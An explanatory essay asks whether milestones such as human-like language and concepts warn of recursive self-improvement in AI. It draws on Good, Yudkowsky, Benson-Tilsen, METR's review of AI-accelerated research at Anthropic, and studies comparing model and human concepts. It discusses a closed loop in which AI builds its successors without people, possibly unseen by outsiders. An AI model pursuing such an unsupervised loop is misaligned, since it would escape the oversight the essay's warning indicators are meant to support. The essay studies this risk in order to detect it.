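# Whether capability milestones give early warning of recursive self-improvement in AI

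## What recursive self-improvement is, and what an early warning would have to do

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each generation makes the next one easier or faster to build. In the strict sense, people play no part in the loop. It attracts interest mostly because it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises faster and faster to far above the human level. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, and researchers disagree about whether one is likely. But AI systems now write code and run experiments at the companies that build them, so what was once speculation now raises the practical question of whether any milestone would give people notice before the loop becomes self-sustaining. A milestone here is a level of capability whose arrival a stated test can date.

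### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion dates from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

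Much of this follows from the definition, but the speed does not. A machine that can design a better machine may still need a long time to do it, and the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. Improvement therefore accelerates only if each gain in design ability outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come but gave no argument that this condition would hold.

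He remarked in passing that it was "fairly probable" that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If he was right, human-level AI would give little warning, because so little would separate it from ultraintelligence. In another aside, he said he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to need great facility with ordinary language, partly so that an instructor could teach it quickly. This was an early version of the idea that human-like language must come before ultraintelligence.

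### Three things that share a name

People now use "recursive self-improvement" for more than the loop Good described, which begins with a machine far more capable than its makers. The loop they argue about today began with much less capable programs, which help researchers who are still better than the programs at important parts of the job.

In its mildest form, recursive self-improvement means that a model assists a human researcher. The researcher decides what to do and does much of the work, while the model writes code, finds errors or monitors a running experiment. As of May 2026, Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging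 Technology, describes some observers who see such help as the early stages of Good's feedback loop and others who compare it to the step from machine code to modern programming languages.

In research under human direction, a person sets the question and judges the answer, and the AI system does the work in between. OpenAI claims to have reached this stage for small projects. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. Anthropic described a similar division of labour in an AI safety project of April 2026. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents (models that act on their own over many steps) designed every experiment.

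Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a closed loop with no people in it, where a system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". An OpenAI employee, writing in his own name in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that November, made a similar distinction. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron was for Iron Age smiths and railways were for laying more railway. In strong recursion, a technology plans and executes the development of its successor, which as far as he knows has never happened. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong.

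The closest outside look at the matter is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic for about eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

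There are no sharp lines between these arrangements, and a loop can be fast with people in it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the process, counts a whole research operation, including its staff, as part of the loop. The model focuses on how much of each gain in capability returns as research productivity, and after what delay. A loop with many people in it can be nearly closed in this sense if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. So a warning might be for either of two events. AI progress may start to drive further progress while people still direct it, or people may drop out of the loop while progress stays slow. An indicator that works well for one event may not work well for the other.

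Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, calls improvement recursive only if a gain strengthens the capacity to produce later gains. An AI system that makes a hundred successive speed-ups to training code has done useful work, but the process is not recursive unless the system or its successor gets better at finding the next speed-up. Wen concludes that existing studies show systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

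### How a language model is built

Most of the systems in question are large language models, and building one involves two kinds of training. In pretraining, engineers feed a huge amount of text to a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and have it predict each next fragment of the text. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Researchers can't determine from theory alone which data, tasks and settings will work best, so they run experiments, often on smaller models, and use the most successful changes in the next large training run. All of this uses compute, the chips and electricity needed for the calculations,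 which is scarce enough that deciding how to divide it is part of the research.

Toner and colleagues sort the human work in these steps into engineering (writing the code for an experiment, monitoring it for crashes, fixing bugs, assembling datasets) and science (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting surprises, allocating compute). AI systems have gone furthest in engineering. One workshop participant from a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises its tasks, far more than he could have made alone. Companies also use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, which once required human judgement.

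When OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by type of work, every category had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on, was still a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. Some steps are also physical. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the manufacture of better AI chips as an example of work that cannot speed up arbitrarily and would therefore slow the loop. Other gains need no training. A forum post, *recursive self improvement is three different things*, treats improvements to "scaffolding", the software that breaks a task into pieces for an unchanged model, as a separate category. These improvements involve no large training run that an outsider could notice.

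### Four tests for a precursor

There are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted when it announced a research project on the subject. A precursor is a milestone that comes before recursive self-improvement in all or most plausible scenarios. To be useful as an early warning, it has to pass four tests: order, lead time, specificity and observability.

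A milestone must come before an event to give early warning of it, so whether it can do so depends on which event the warning is for. "AI writes most of a laboratory's code" very probably comes before a closed loop, but it cannot warn of AI-assisted research, because it is AI-assisted research. A milestone may also not come first if there is a way to bypass it. If a system could become excellent at designing AI without ever holding a conversation as a person does, conversation would come first on only some routes, and people who waited for it might wait too long.

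Lead time, the time between the milestone and the event, can be too short or too long. Good's guess about doubling the cost shows how it could be too short. It was too long in a case Good recalled from 1946, when the mathematician M. H. A. Newman suggested to him that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". The suggestion was a correct sign that machines would one day help with intellectual work, but it came some eighty years before anyone had software that could work as a research intern, too early for any government to draft a sensible response.

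A milestone is specific if it rarely occurs without the event following. People waste resources each time they respond to a false alarm, and after a few they stop responding.

The most informative signs are hard to observe from outside because they lie inside companies. Toner and colleagues describe how AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. Even an invited inspection gives the public only a partial view. Anthropic opened its data to METR, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR also judged that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In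 a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical essay by Salvaggio (2026), mentions the same redactions alongside the share sale that Anthropic planned for that month. A company about to sell shares has a motive to look fast, and readers cannot correct for this without seeing the evidence.

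The tests also pull against each other. A milestone closer to the event will usually be more specific, and it leaves less time.

### Usable warning, in months and in odds

Lead time overstates what people get, since they spend part of it finding out and part of it reacting. Usable warning is the lead time minus the time needed to notice the milestone and the time needed to respond. Take a milestone that arrives 18 months before the event. Observers need 6 months to establish that it has arrived, and the response, perhaps a new law or a set of safeguards, takes 9 months to put in place:

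18 − 6 − 9 = 3 months

Three months is a thin margin when nobody knows the lead time beforehand. If the lead time had been 14 months, the same response would have been ready one month after the event. People can do little about the lead time, but they can notice sooner and prepare the response in advance. Noticing could be faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 5 November 2026, the nonprofit METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, about sixteen weeks before the review.

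The subtraction assumes that the event is coming. Whether it is coming is a matter of probability, and here specificity does most of the work. Good, a statistician as well as a mathematician, held that every practical inference should take into account both the initial probability of a hypothesis and the weight of the new evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(loop | milestone) = P(milestone | loop) × P(loop) ÷ P(milestone)

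The left side is the probability that a closed loop will form, given that the milestone has occurred. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. An observer starts with a 20% probability that a closed loop will form within ten years. Milestone A occurs within the first three years in 99% of the futures that contain a loop and in 95% of those that do not. The probability of both the milestone and the loop is 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, and the probability of the milestone without the loop is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. When A occurs, the observer's probability of a loop therefore rises from 20% to 0.198 ÷ (0.198 + 0.76), or just under 21%. A passes the order test about as well as any milestone could, but its arrival provides almost no new information about whether a loop will form.

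Milestone B occurs in the same three years in 80% of the futures with a loop and in 5% of those without. It is the less dependable precursor because it is absent from a fifth of the futures with a loop. But its arrival raises the observer's probability of a loop from 20% to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.04), which is 80%.

If the three years pass without milestone A, the observer's probability of a loop drops from 20% to just under 5%. A milestone that would occur in nearly every future can therefore reassure observers, but only until it occurs.

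Real evidence about AI research may look more like A than like B. Most participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected companies to use AI more and more in AI research, but there was no consensus on whether progress would then accelerate or level off. If both camps expect this growth in use, seeing it happen does little to show which is right. The workshop concluded that new data may not settle the dispute, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

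## The argument that human-like concepts and language must come first

The oldest candidate for a precursor is human-like command of concepts and language. If a machine has to think and talk roughly as people do before it can improve itself, anyone who watches for that ability will see it before the loop closes. Good supplied part of the case for this in the 1960s, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied more in 2002. Neither set it out in full, but their pieces fit together like this:

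1. Improving AI is research.
2. Research needs concepts that a researcher can combine, extend to new cases and communicate to others.
3. Concepts of this kind are the ones that human language expresses.
4. So a system able to improve itself will first show human-like command of concepts and language.

A concept here is a reusable idea that covers many cases, including new ones. In Good's example, someone who has never connected the words "ferry" and "fare" can still see that they go together as "bus" and "fare" do, because ferries and buses are both vehicles. A machine that only counted how often words occur together would miss the link until it had enough examples. Researchers generalize in the same way when they apply a technique from one problem to another.

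### What Good tied to translation, and what he said about meaning

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good thought that how widely computers came to be used would depend largely on whether people could program them in ordinary typed language. He wrote that this would become possible "if and only if nearly perfect mechanical translation becomes possible", because translation of that quality needs a deep analysis of meaning, a point he credited to Margaret Masterman. He did not say that the intelligence explosion must also wait for machine translation.

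The explosion comes later in the essay and has other conditions. People would have to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Language comes in only through the machine's education, which would include talking with it. Good made translation a condition only for programming in plain language, which would be useful with or without an explosion.

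His 1965 paper comes closer to the full argument. In it, he called it "very possible" that natural languages, or something analogous to them, are an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. This is a tentative version of premises 2 and 3, and he gave no argument for it.

He did argue that an intelligent machine must represent meaning in some physical form, for reasons of economy. Suppose that people can express each proposition in 100 different sentences, and that a machine stores every sentence separately. To record that two propositions are associated, it has to link each way of stating the first to each way of stating the second:

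100 × 100 = 10,000 links

A machine that stores each meaning once needs only one link. Good admitted that the figure of 100 was a pure guess, but any number well above 1 means far fewer links. This is a good reason to expect any system with limited memory to represent meanings, but it gives no reason to expect those representations to resemble human ones.

Good considered two ways for a machine to get such representations. Designers could invent a "canonical language" that reduces every statement to a standard form. He thought this extremely difficult and perhaps a job for an ultraintelligent machine. In that case, command of meaning would come after ultraintelligence, too late to serve as a warning of it. He preferred a neural network, which he believed could learn meaning much as a child does, through positive and negative reinforcement, before its designers had solved all the problems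 of semantics.

How much warning people get depends on how AI comes to understand language. If designers had to solve semantics first, they would have a theory they could publish and outsiders could read. If a network learns meaning during training, people find out only by testing it afterward, and the company that trained it can run those tests first.

### Five levels, from code to deliberation

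Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave a more detailed account of which abilities rest on which. He divided a mind into five levels, each built on the one below:

- code, meaning programs and data structures, which correspond to neurons in a person
- sensory modalities, such as vision, which pick out features like edges and textures from raw input
- concepts, which are patterns abstracted from experience and stored for reuse
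- thoughts, which are temporary structures of concepts, typically a sentence in the head
- deliberation, the sequences of thoughts with which a mind explains, predicts, plans, designs and discovers

To show how much happens at the middle levels, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges. His mind had to apply "triangular" to the bulb's shape, turn a flat figure into a solid one, notice that a glass pyramid would have dangerously sharp edges, and round them off. He estimated that all of this took less than a second. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a label linked to other labels lacks what it needs to do this. Yudkowsky thought that much of early AI had failed because it tried to reproduce the higher levels without the lower ones.

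Designing a better AI belongs to the top level, so it depends on thoughts and concepts. Yudkowsky therefore expected true recursive self-improvement only after a system had reached significant general intelligence. This is the strongest support either writer gives the argument.

But although each level depends on the one before it, the levels need not appear one after another. In evolution, senses developed for hundreds of millions of years before any animal could deliberate. Yudkowsky expected a designed AI to start with primitive versions of all its parts, already working together. Crude concepts and a crude ability to design could then appear at about the same time, so the concepts would give little warning of the design ability.

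The theory is also unproven. Yudkowsky offered the light bulb as an illustration and said it was not evidence. Engineers have since produced fluent language by training networks to predict text, without first building the kind of sensory level he described, so a machine can acquire at least some of these abilities in another way.

### Can AI improve without research?

Premise 1 is too strong. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, improves code without understanding what the code is for. Evolution is a more impressive example because it produced human intelligence. Yudkowsky describes it as design-and-test with zero intelligence, which works only because it applies selection pressure over a very long time.

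In principle, people could skip concepts altogether by simulating evolution on computers. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, doubts that this would be quick. He expects that a first attempt at a large simulated evolution would produce basically nothing. Researchers could speed it up with shortcuts, but a shortcut that saves computing may also rule out a direction of search that mattered. They would need new ideas to find good shortcuts, so this route would still depend on concepts.

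Narrow engineering skill is a more plausible route to self-improvement without human-like concepts and language. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have no sense organ for code and must reason their way through it. He thought an AI with a built-in sense for code might beat people at programming well before it matched their general ability. Something similar may have happened already, since Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges while people still choose the research questions.

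Such skill may not be enough for recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected an early system to work on small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that its programmers supplied. If it finds improvements by searching through possibilities, each further step takes more searching than the last, which he described as "an exponential investment for a linear improvement".

Benson-Tilsen makes a related point with arithmetic. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, of which task A takes 50 and tasks B and C take 25 each. If a tool cuts A to 1 hour, the job takes 51 hours and the speed almost doubles. If a better tool cuts A to 0.1 hours, the job takes 50.1 hours, which is barely faster. If A is engineering and B is coming up with really new ideas, progress in engineering alone soon does little to speed up the whole job.

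These arguments rest on models of the process and have no experimental support. They also assume that nobody else does tasks B and C, but in a company, people do them. A system with superb engineering skill and few concepts could speed up AI progress a good deal while people supply the ideas. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible if recursive self-improvement means a closed loop than if it means AI progress driving further progress under human direction.

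### Using old concepts and forming new ones

Even a closed loop might manage with the concepts that people already have, though Benson-Tilsen is sceptical. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that gains its influence as humanity did, by working out how to work things out. He thinks that people will first make such a system by combining significant ideas, such as search and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers in training). He also thinks, though not very strongly, that nobody yet has all the ideas required.

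He doubts that language models can supply the missing ones. In his view, the models have "fixed, partial concepts with fixed, partial understanding". A model can combine its concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, but it does not rework them to fit a new context, so it will eventually fail to follow an analogy that a person would find easy. More training adds concepts, mostly ones already in the data, and it takes far more data than a person needs.

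Others think existing concepts are enough. Benson-Tilsen reports the claim that the "convex hull" of existing concepts, meaning everything reachable by combining them, could already set off fast and unbounded recursive self-improvement. This is plausible because powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, and most human researchers spend most of their time applying ideas they learned from someone else. A system that is poor at forming concepts might also make up for it by trying many variations and training on the ones that work.

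Part of this dispute is about AI research and has little to do with language models. A system that is skilled only at using existing concepts can find the next ten big improvements if they all recombine known techniques. But if one of them needs an idea that nobody has had, the system will get stuck there or wait for a person. Nobody knows whether such an idea will be needed, and examining the models will not settle it.

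The rest of the dispute is about the models. In a forum reply collected in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, Benson-Tilsen answers someone who thought that current models have basically all the tools a moderately smart person has for generating new ideas. The suggestion baffled him. He thinks people fail to appreciate how much a child does in constructing its world.

In the LessWrong exchange, Benson-Tilsen proposed a test of whether a model can form a new concept. Researchers would remove everything about angular momentum, a measure of rotational motion, from the model's training data. They would then give the model some examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions about the missing idea. Another participant expected near-future models to pass a version of this test. Benson-Tilsen said that, on reflection, he would not be very surprised if they did, and that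 his example was confused. Physicists had studied angular momentum in detail well before mathematicians developed the cross product, the operation that textbooks now use to define it, so it is unclear whether the researchers should delete the cross product too. He concluded that most concepts develop gradually over intellectual history, which makes it hard to say exactly when a person or machine has formed one.

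He has since conceded that models may form some new but impoverished concepts. He has also said he would be alarmed by a model that produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at about the same rate, in a field that needs them. This milestone would be much more specific than fluent language, but it would come late, because a system that can do this can already do much of a scientist's job.

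The essay dates from July 2023, and its description of language models may not fit those of 2026, but its most useful point for early warning does not depend on the year. When a person says certain things about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person has a feel for the objects and would recognise them in a new setting. Benson-Tilsen thinks this inference fails for language models, because developers train them on short, easily scored tasks with plenty of examples. If he is right, language and concepts are separate milestones, and a model could become fluent years before it has the understanding that fluency signals in a person. An observer who treated the two as one milestone would then warn of recursive self-improvement too soon.

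### Must the concepts be human?

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three, because research needs communication but a group of machines could communicate without words. Good wrote of natural languages "or something analogous to them", which leaves room for a language that no person speaks. He expected machines to communicate with one another by methods they would suggest themselves, since speech is slow. Yudkowsky likewise expected advanced AIs to share thoughts and skills directly, in whatever internal form they store them.

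An AI's concepts might also be strange. According to Yudkowsky, a mind abstracts its concepts from its sensory input. An AI with a sense for code would therefore form concepts from patterns in code, and people need not have names for them. Such a system could be very good at designing AI even if it were bad at conversation.

Human-like language is still likely to come first on the route AI developers are taking, for a practical reason. Good wanted the machine to have language so that its instructor could teach it and later learn from it. Companies today similarly train models on human text and need systems that can take instructions from their staff and report back. As long as people direct the research, a system that cannot talk to them is of limited use. This does not show that human-like language is necessary on every route, and a system that started with human concepts could drift away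 from them once it no longer had to explain itself to anyone.

### A necessary condition carries no date

If all these objections fail and the argument is sound, a closed loop requires human-like language and concepts. The loop could still close fifty years after they arrive, or one day after. Estimating this lead time requires an estimate of how long the remaining steps take, which the premises don't provide.

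Good's guesses imply a short gap. In 1962 he thought that once people could build a machine with a baby's latent intelligence, they could build one with the baby Newton's for a small percentage more in cost. In 1965 he added that most of the struggle would be reaching an ape's intelligence, because a baby's first grasp of the world is more remarkable than anything it learns later. If so, most of the work is done by the time a machine can talk. But he assumed that machines would develop in roughly the order that animals did. Language models learned to write from text without first acquiring an ape's skill with physical objects, so much of the work he described may still lie ahead of them.

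Benson-Tilsen's estimates suggest a long gap between fluent language and AGI. In 2023, when fluent language models were already in wide use, he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years and put his median at about 2075. He claimed little confidence in these figures and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding is needed. Someone who accepts that language comes first could therefore still expect anything from a few years' warning to half a century.

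A necessary condition also doesn't guarantee that the event will follow. Good described a future in which machine intelligence reaches a ceiling. The machines translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, and they transform scientific research, but most of their work looks uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Any explosive progress would then have to come from specially bred human geniuses. Good thought it "odds on" that there is no such ceiling. If there is one, machines will still learn to talk, and people may not be able to tell from their early conversation that the ceiling exists.

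## How human-like AI concepts have become, and what followed the language milestones

If human-like concepts and language are a precursor of recursive self-improvement, models should reach them before it begins. Researchers have measured how closely the concepts of AI models resemble those of people, and public tests record when models reached human scores in language and abstraction. These dates can now be compared with a speedup at Anthropic, where METR found that progress has run at about twice its earlier rate since October 2025. This is a measured case of AI speeding up AI research, though not a closed loop, because people still direct the work.

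### Comparing a model's concepts with a person's

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that encodes a concept in a person or a model. Researchers compare how people and models relate concepts to each other, such as whether both place dogs closer to cats than to cars. They can't directly compare a person's representation of a dog with a model's, because one consists of firing neurons and the other of numbers.

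The odd-one-out task is one way to measure how human-like a model's concepts are. A participant sees three objects and picks the one that fits least well. Someone who picks the car from a dog, a cat and a car has in effect judged the dog and the cat to be the most similar pair. From many such choices, researchers can build a similarity matrix, a table that scores how similar each object is to every other. They do the same for a model and correlate the two tables. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

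Researchers can also scan people's brains while they look at pictures, then check how well a model's numbers for the pictured objects predict the activity at each point in the brain.

For language, they often use reading times, because people slow down at words they do not expect. A language model gives every possible next word a probability p, from which researchers calculate the word's surprisal:

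surprisal = −log₂ p

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. If a model's surprisal is high where readers slow down, its expectations resemble theirs.

### Objects, categories and colours

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest odd-one-out study. It covers 1,854 everyday objects, which can form 1.06 billion triplets. It compares 4.7 million judgments from each of two models with the same number from people. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures.

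A fitting procedure then gave every object a score on each of a few dozen dimensions, such as how animal-related it is. Two objects that score highly on the same dimensions have a high similarity s. For objects i, j and k, the predicted chance that k is the odd one out is:

P(k) = e^s(i,j) ÷ (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dog and the cat have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 with the car. The predicted chance that the car is the odd one out is then 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7), or about 79%. The procedure adjusts the similarity scores until such predictions match the actual choices as closely as possible.

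Earlier work had found 66 dimensions behind the human choices, so Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly (above 0.4) with a human one. Like people, both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. The models mostly lacked the human dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, but they split food and clothing more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables and headwear. In one comparison with brain scans, Gemini's dimensions did about 85% as well as the human ones and GPT-3.5's about 60%. Both models are now several generations old.

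Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked inside a model that had learned only to predict text, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. After 24 examples, it gave the exact word 89% of the time. They then used its internal activity to predict which object people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree with one another, even a perfect account of their shared judgments would reach only about 67.7%. The model therefore covered a little over half of the possible distance:

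(52.4 − 33.3) ÷ (67.7 − 33.3) = 56%

It did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap across about 4,442 words. Models trained on text come close to people on features such as a word's emotional tone, but fall short on features that people learn by seeing, touching and moving. These gaps probably matter little for early warning, since AI research consists mostly of text, code and mathematics.

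*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) describes differences that could matter more. It compares more than 40 models with results from classic psychology experiments on 1,049 items in 34 categories. Grouping the items by their representations in the models produced groups that matched the human categories fairly well, at about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But people also consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation with these judgments was below 0.2.

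To explain the difference, Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the items by a single number, with β setting the balance between its two parts:

L = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. If eight items form two groups of four, the group gives log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. If every item has its own group, the group gives all 3 bits. Spread is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their group, so it is large when groups contain dissimilar items. A low L means that the grouping has low complexity but still keeps similar items together.

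The models' groupings had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, whereas people keep details that look inefficient but help them reason flexibly. The method may explain part of this result, because the researchers formed the models' groups with a procedure that minimises spread. They also found no correlation between L and scores on a broad test of knowledge, so we can infer little from L about what a model can do.

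The two studies of internal activity disagree partly because they looked at different things. For typicality, Shani and colleagues mostly used a model's stored representation of a single word, before any context has affected it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the activity that followed a full description and a series of examples. This activity predicted human ratings of features such as an animal's speed or size quite well (median correlation 0.82). So a regulator who made "human-like concepts" a milestone could declare it reached or not, depending on the method.

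### Human-likeness does not reliably rise with capability

An indicator is easiest to use if it rises as the danger approaches, because people can then set a threshold for it. On some measures, AI concepts become more human-like as capability rises. GPT-4's ratings of words were closer to human ratings than GPT-3.5's were, according to *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study of 4,442 words. The gain was associated with GPT-4's additional training on images.

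Xu, Zhang and colleagues report evidence that seems stronger, but it compares models with Llama 3, another strong model, rather than with people. Across dozens of models, those whose concepts had a structure more like Llama 3's also did better on tests of understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. This shows that good models resemble one another, which could be true even if they were all becoming less human-like in the same way.

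On other measures, more capable models are no more human-like. BERT, which Google released in 2018, matched human categories better than the typical model that Shani and colleagues tested, and at least as well as some models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec, a 2013 program that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, came close to current models. By this standard, software had roughly human categories in 2013, twelve years before AI research sped up.

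Reading times are one case where human-likeness falls. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion adjustable numbers. They used the reading times of 181 people who read stories at their own pace and the eye movements of 10 people who read newspaper editorials. For each model, they measured how much its surprisal improved a statistical prediction that already included factors such as word length and position.

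The smallest model in each family improved predictions of reading time the most, and each larger one did worse than the one before. Earlier researchers had expected the opposite, because larger models predict upcoming words better. Oh and Schuler found that the larger models especially underestimated how long people spend on names. These models have memorised so much text that they assign low surprisal to names that slow readers down.

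A follow-up by Oh (2023), *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, traced the effect mainly to the amount of training data. For most of the models tested, the match with human reading was best after about two billion training tokens (word fragments) and then got worse. Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 7,500 times as many.

A measure that rises and then falls gives poor warning, because a low score could mean either that a system is not yet human-like or that it has already passed its most human-like stage. Observers who waited for a complete match might wait forever while the system became better at research. The evidence is limited, because the reading studies used models that are small by current standards and nobody has published such comparisons for the unreleased models that now speed up Anthropic's work. But none of the evidence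 supports using resemblance to people as a general measure of progress.

### Fluency and reasoning inside one model

The argument for human-like concepts requires a system that can combine concepts and apply them to new problems, even if its concepts don't match people's in every detail. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for representations that a model can put into words and found that the model also uses them to reason.

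A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. The researchers made small changes to the activity at a given layer and calculated how much each change would raise or lower the chance of every word in the model's vocabulary, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to remove the effect of any one context. The resulting tool, the Jacobian lens, turns the activity at a layer into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce.

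These words often name steps that the model never writes down. When the researchers had a model complete a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the word "spider" appeared in the lens, although neither the question nor the answer contained it. They then replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

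The model can use the same pattern for several purposes, as it should if the pattern represents a concept. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.

Another experiment is more relevant to language as a milestone. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo, where it had previously named Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. More broadly, models with these representations suppressed still spoke fluently but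 struggled with complex internal reasoning.

So fluent language and flexible reasoning depend on partly separate mechanisms, even within one model. This fits Benson-Tilsen's suspicion that they are separate milestones, though it does not show that AI reaches one years before the other. A test of fluency can therefore miss flexible reasoning, which matters more for research.

The study's framework comes from a theory of the human brain in which a small "global workspace" makes selected information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the models share many of the workspace's functions but only some of its structure. The representations they found are limited in capacity and available to many processes, but the models lack the feedback loops the theory describes. The lens is also incomplete, since it mostly finds concepts the model can express as a single token.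 Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two consciousness researchers, explain in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their queries, so the work was not wholly independent of its reviewers.

### When models passed the tests

Public tests give firmer dates than studies of representations. Translation is a natural place to start because Good had tied programming in ordinary language to nearly perfect machine translation. In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system matched professional translators on a standard set of news stories. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) challenged such claims in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, finding that raters preferred human translations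 more strongly when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences. March 2018 is therefore the date of a claim about news translation, and that claim falls well short of the near-perfection Good had in mind.

Winograd schemas were meant to test common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011, believing that a program would need knowledge of the world to pass it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2022), co-written by two people who had helped design the challenge, reports that several language models got more than 90% right by 2019.

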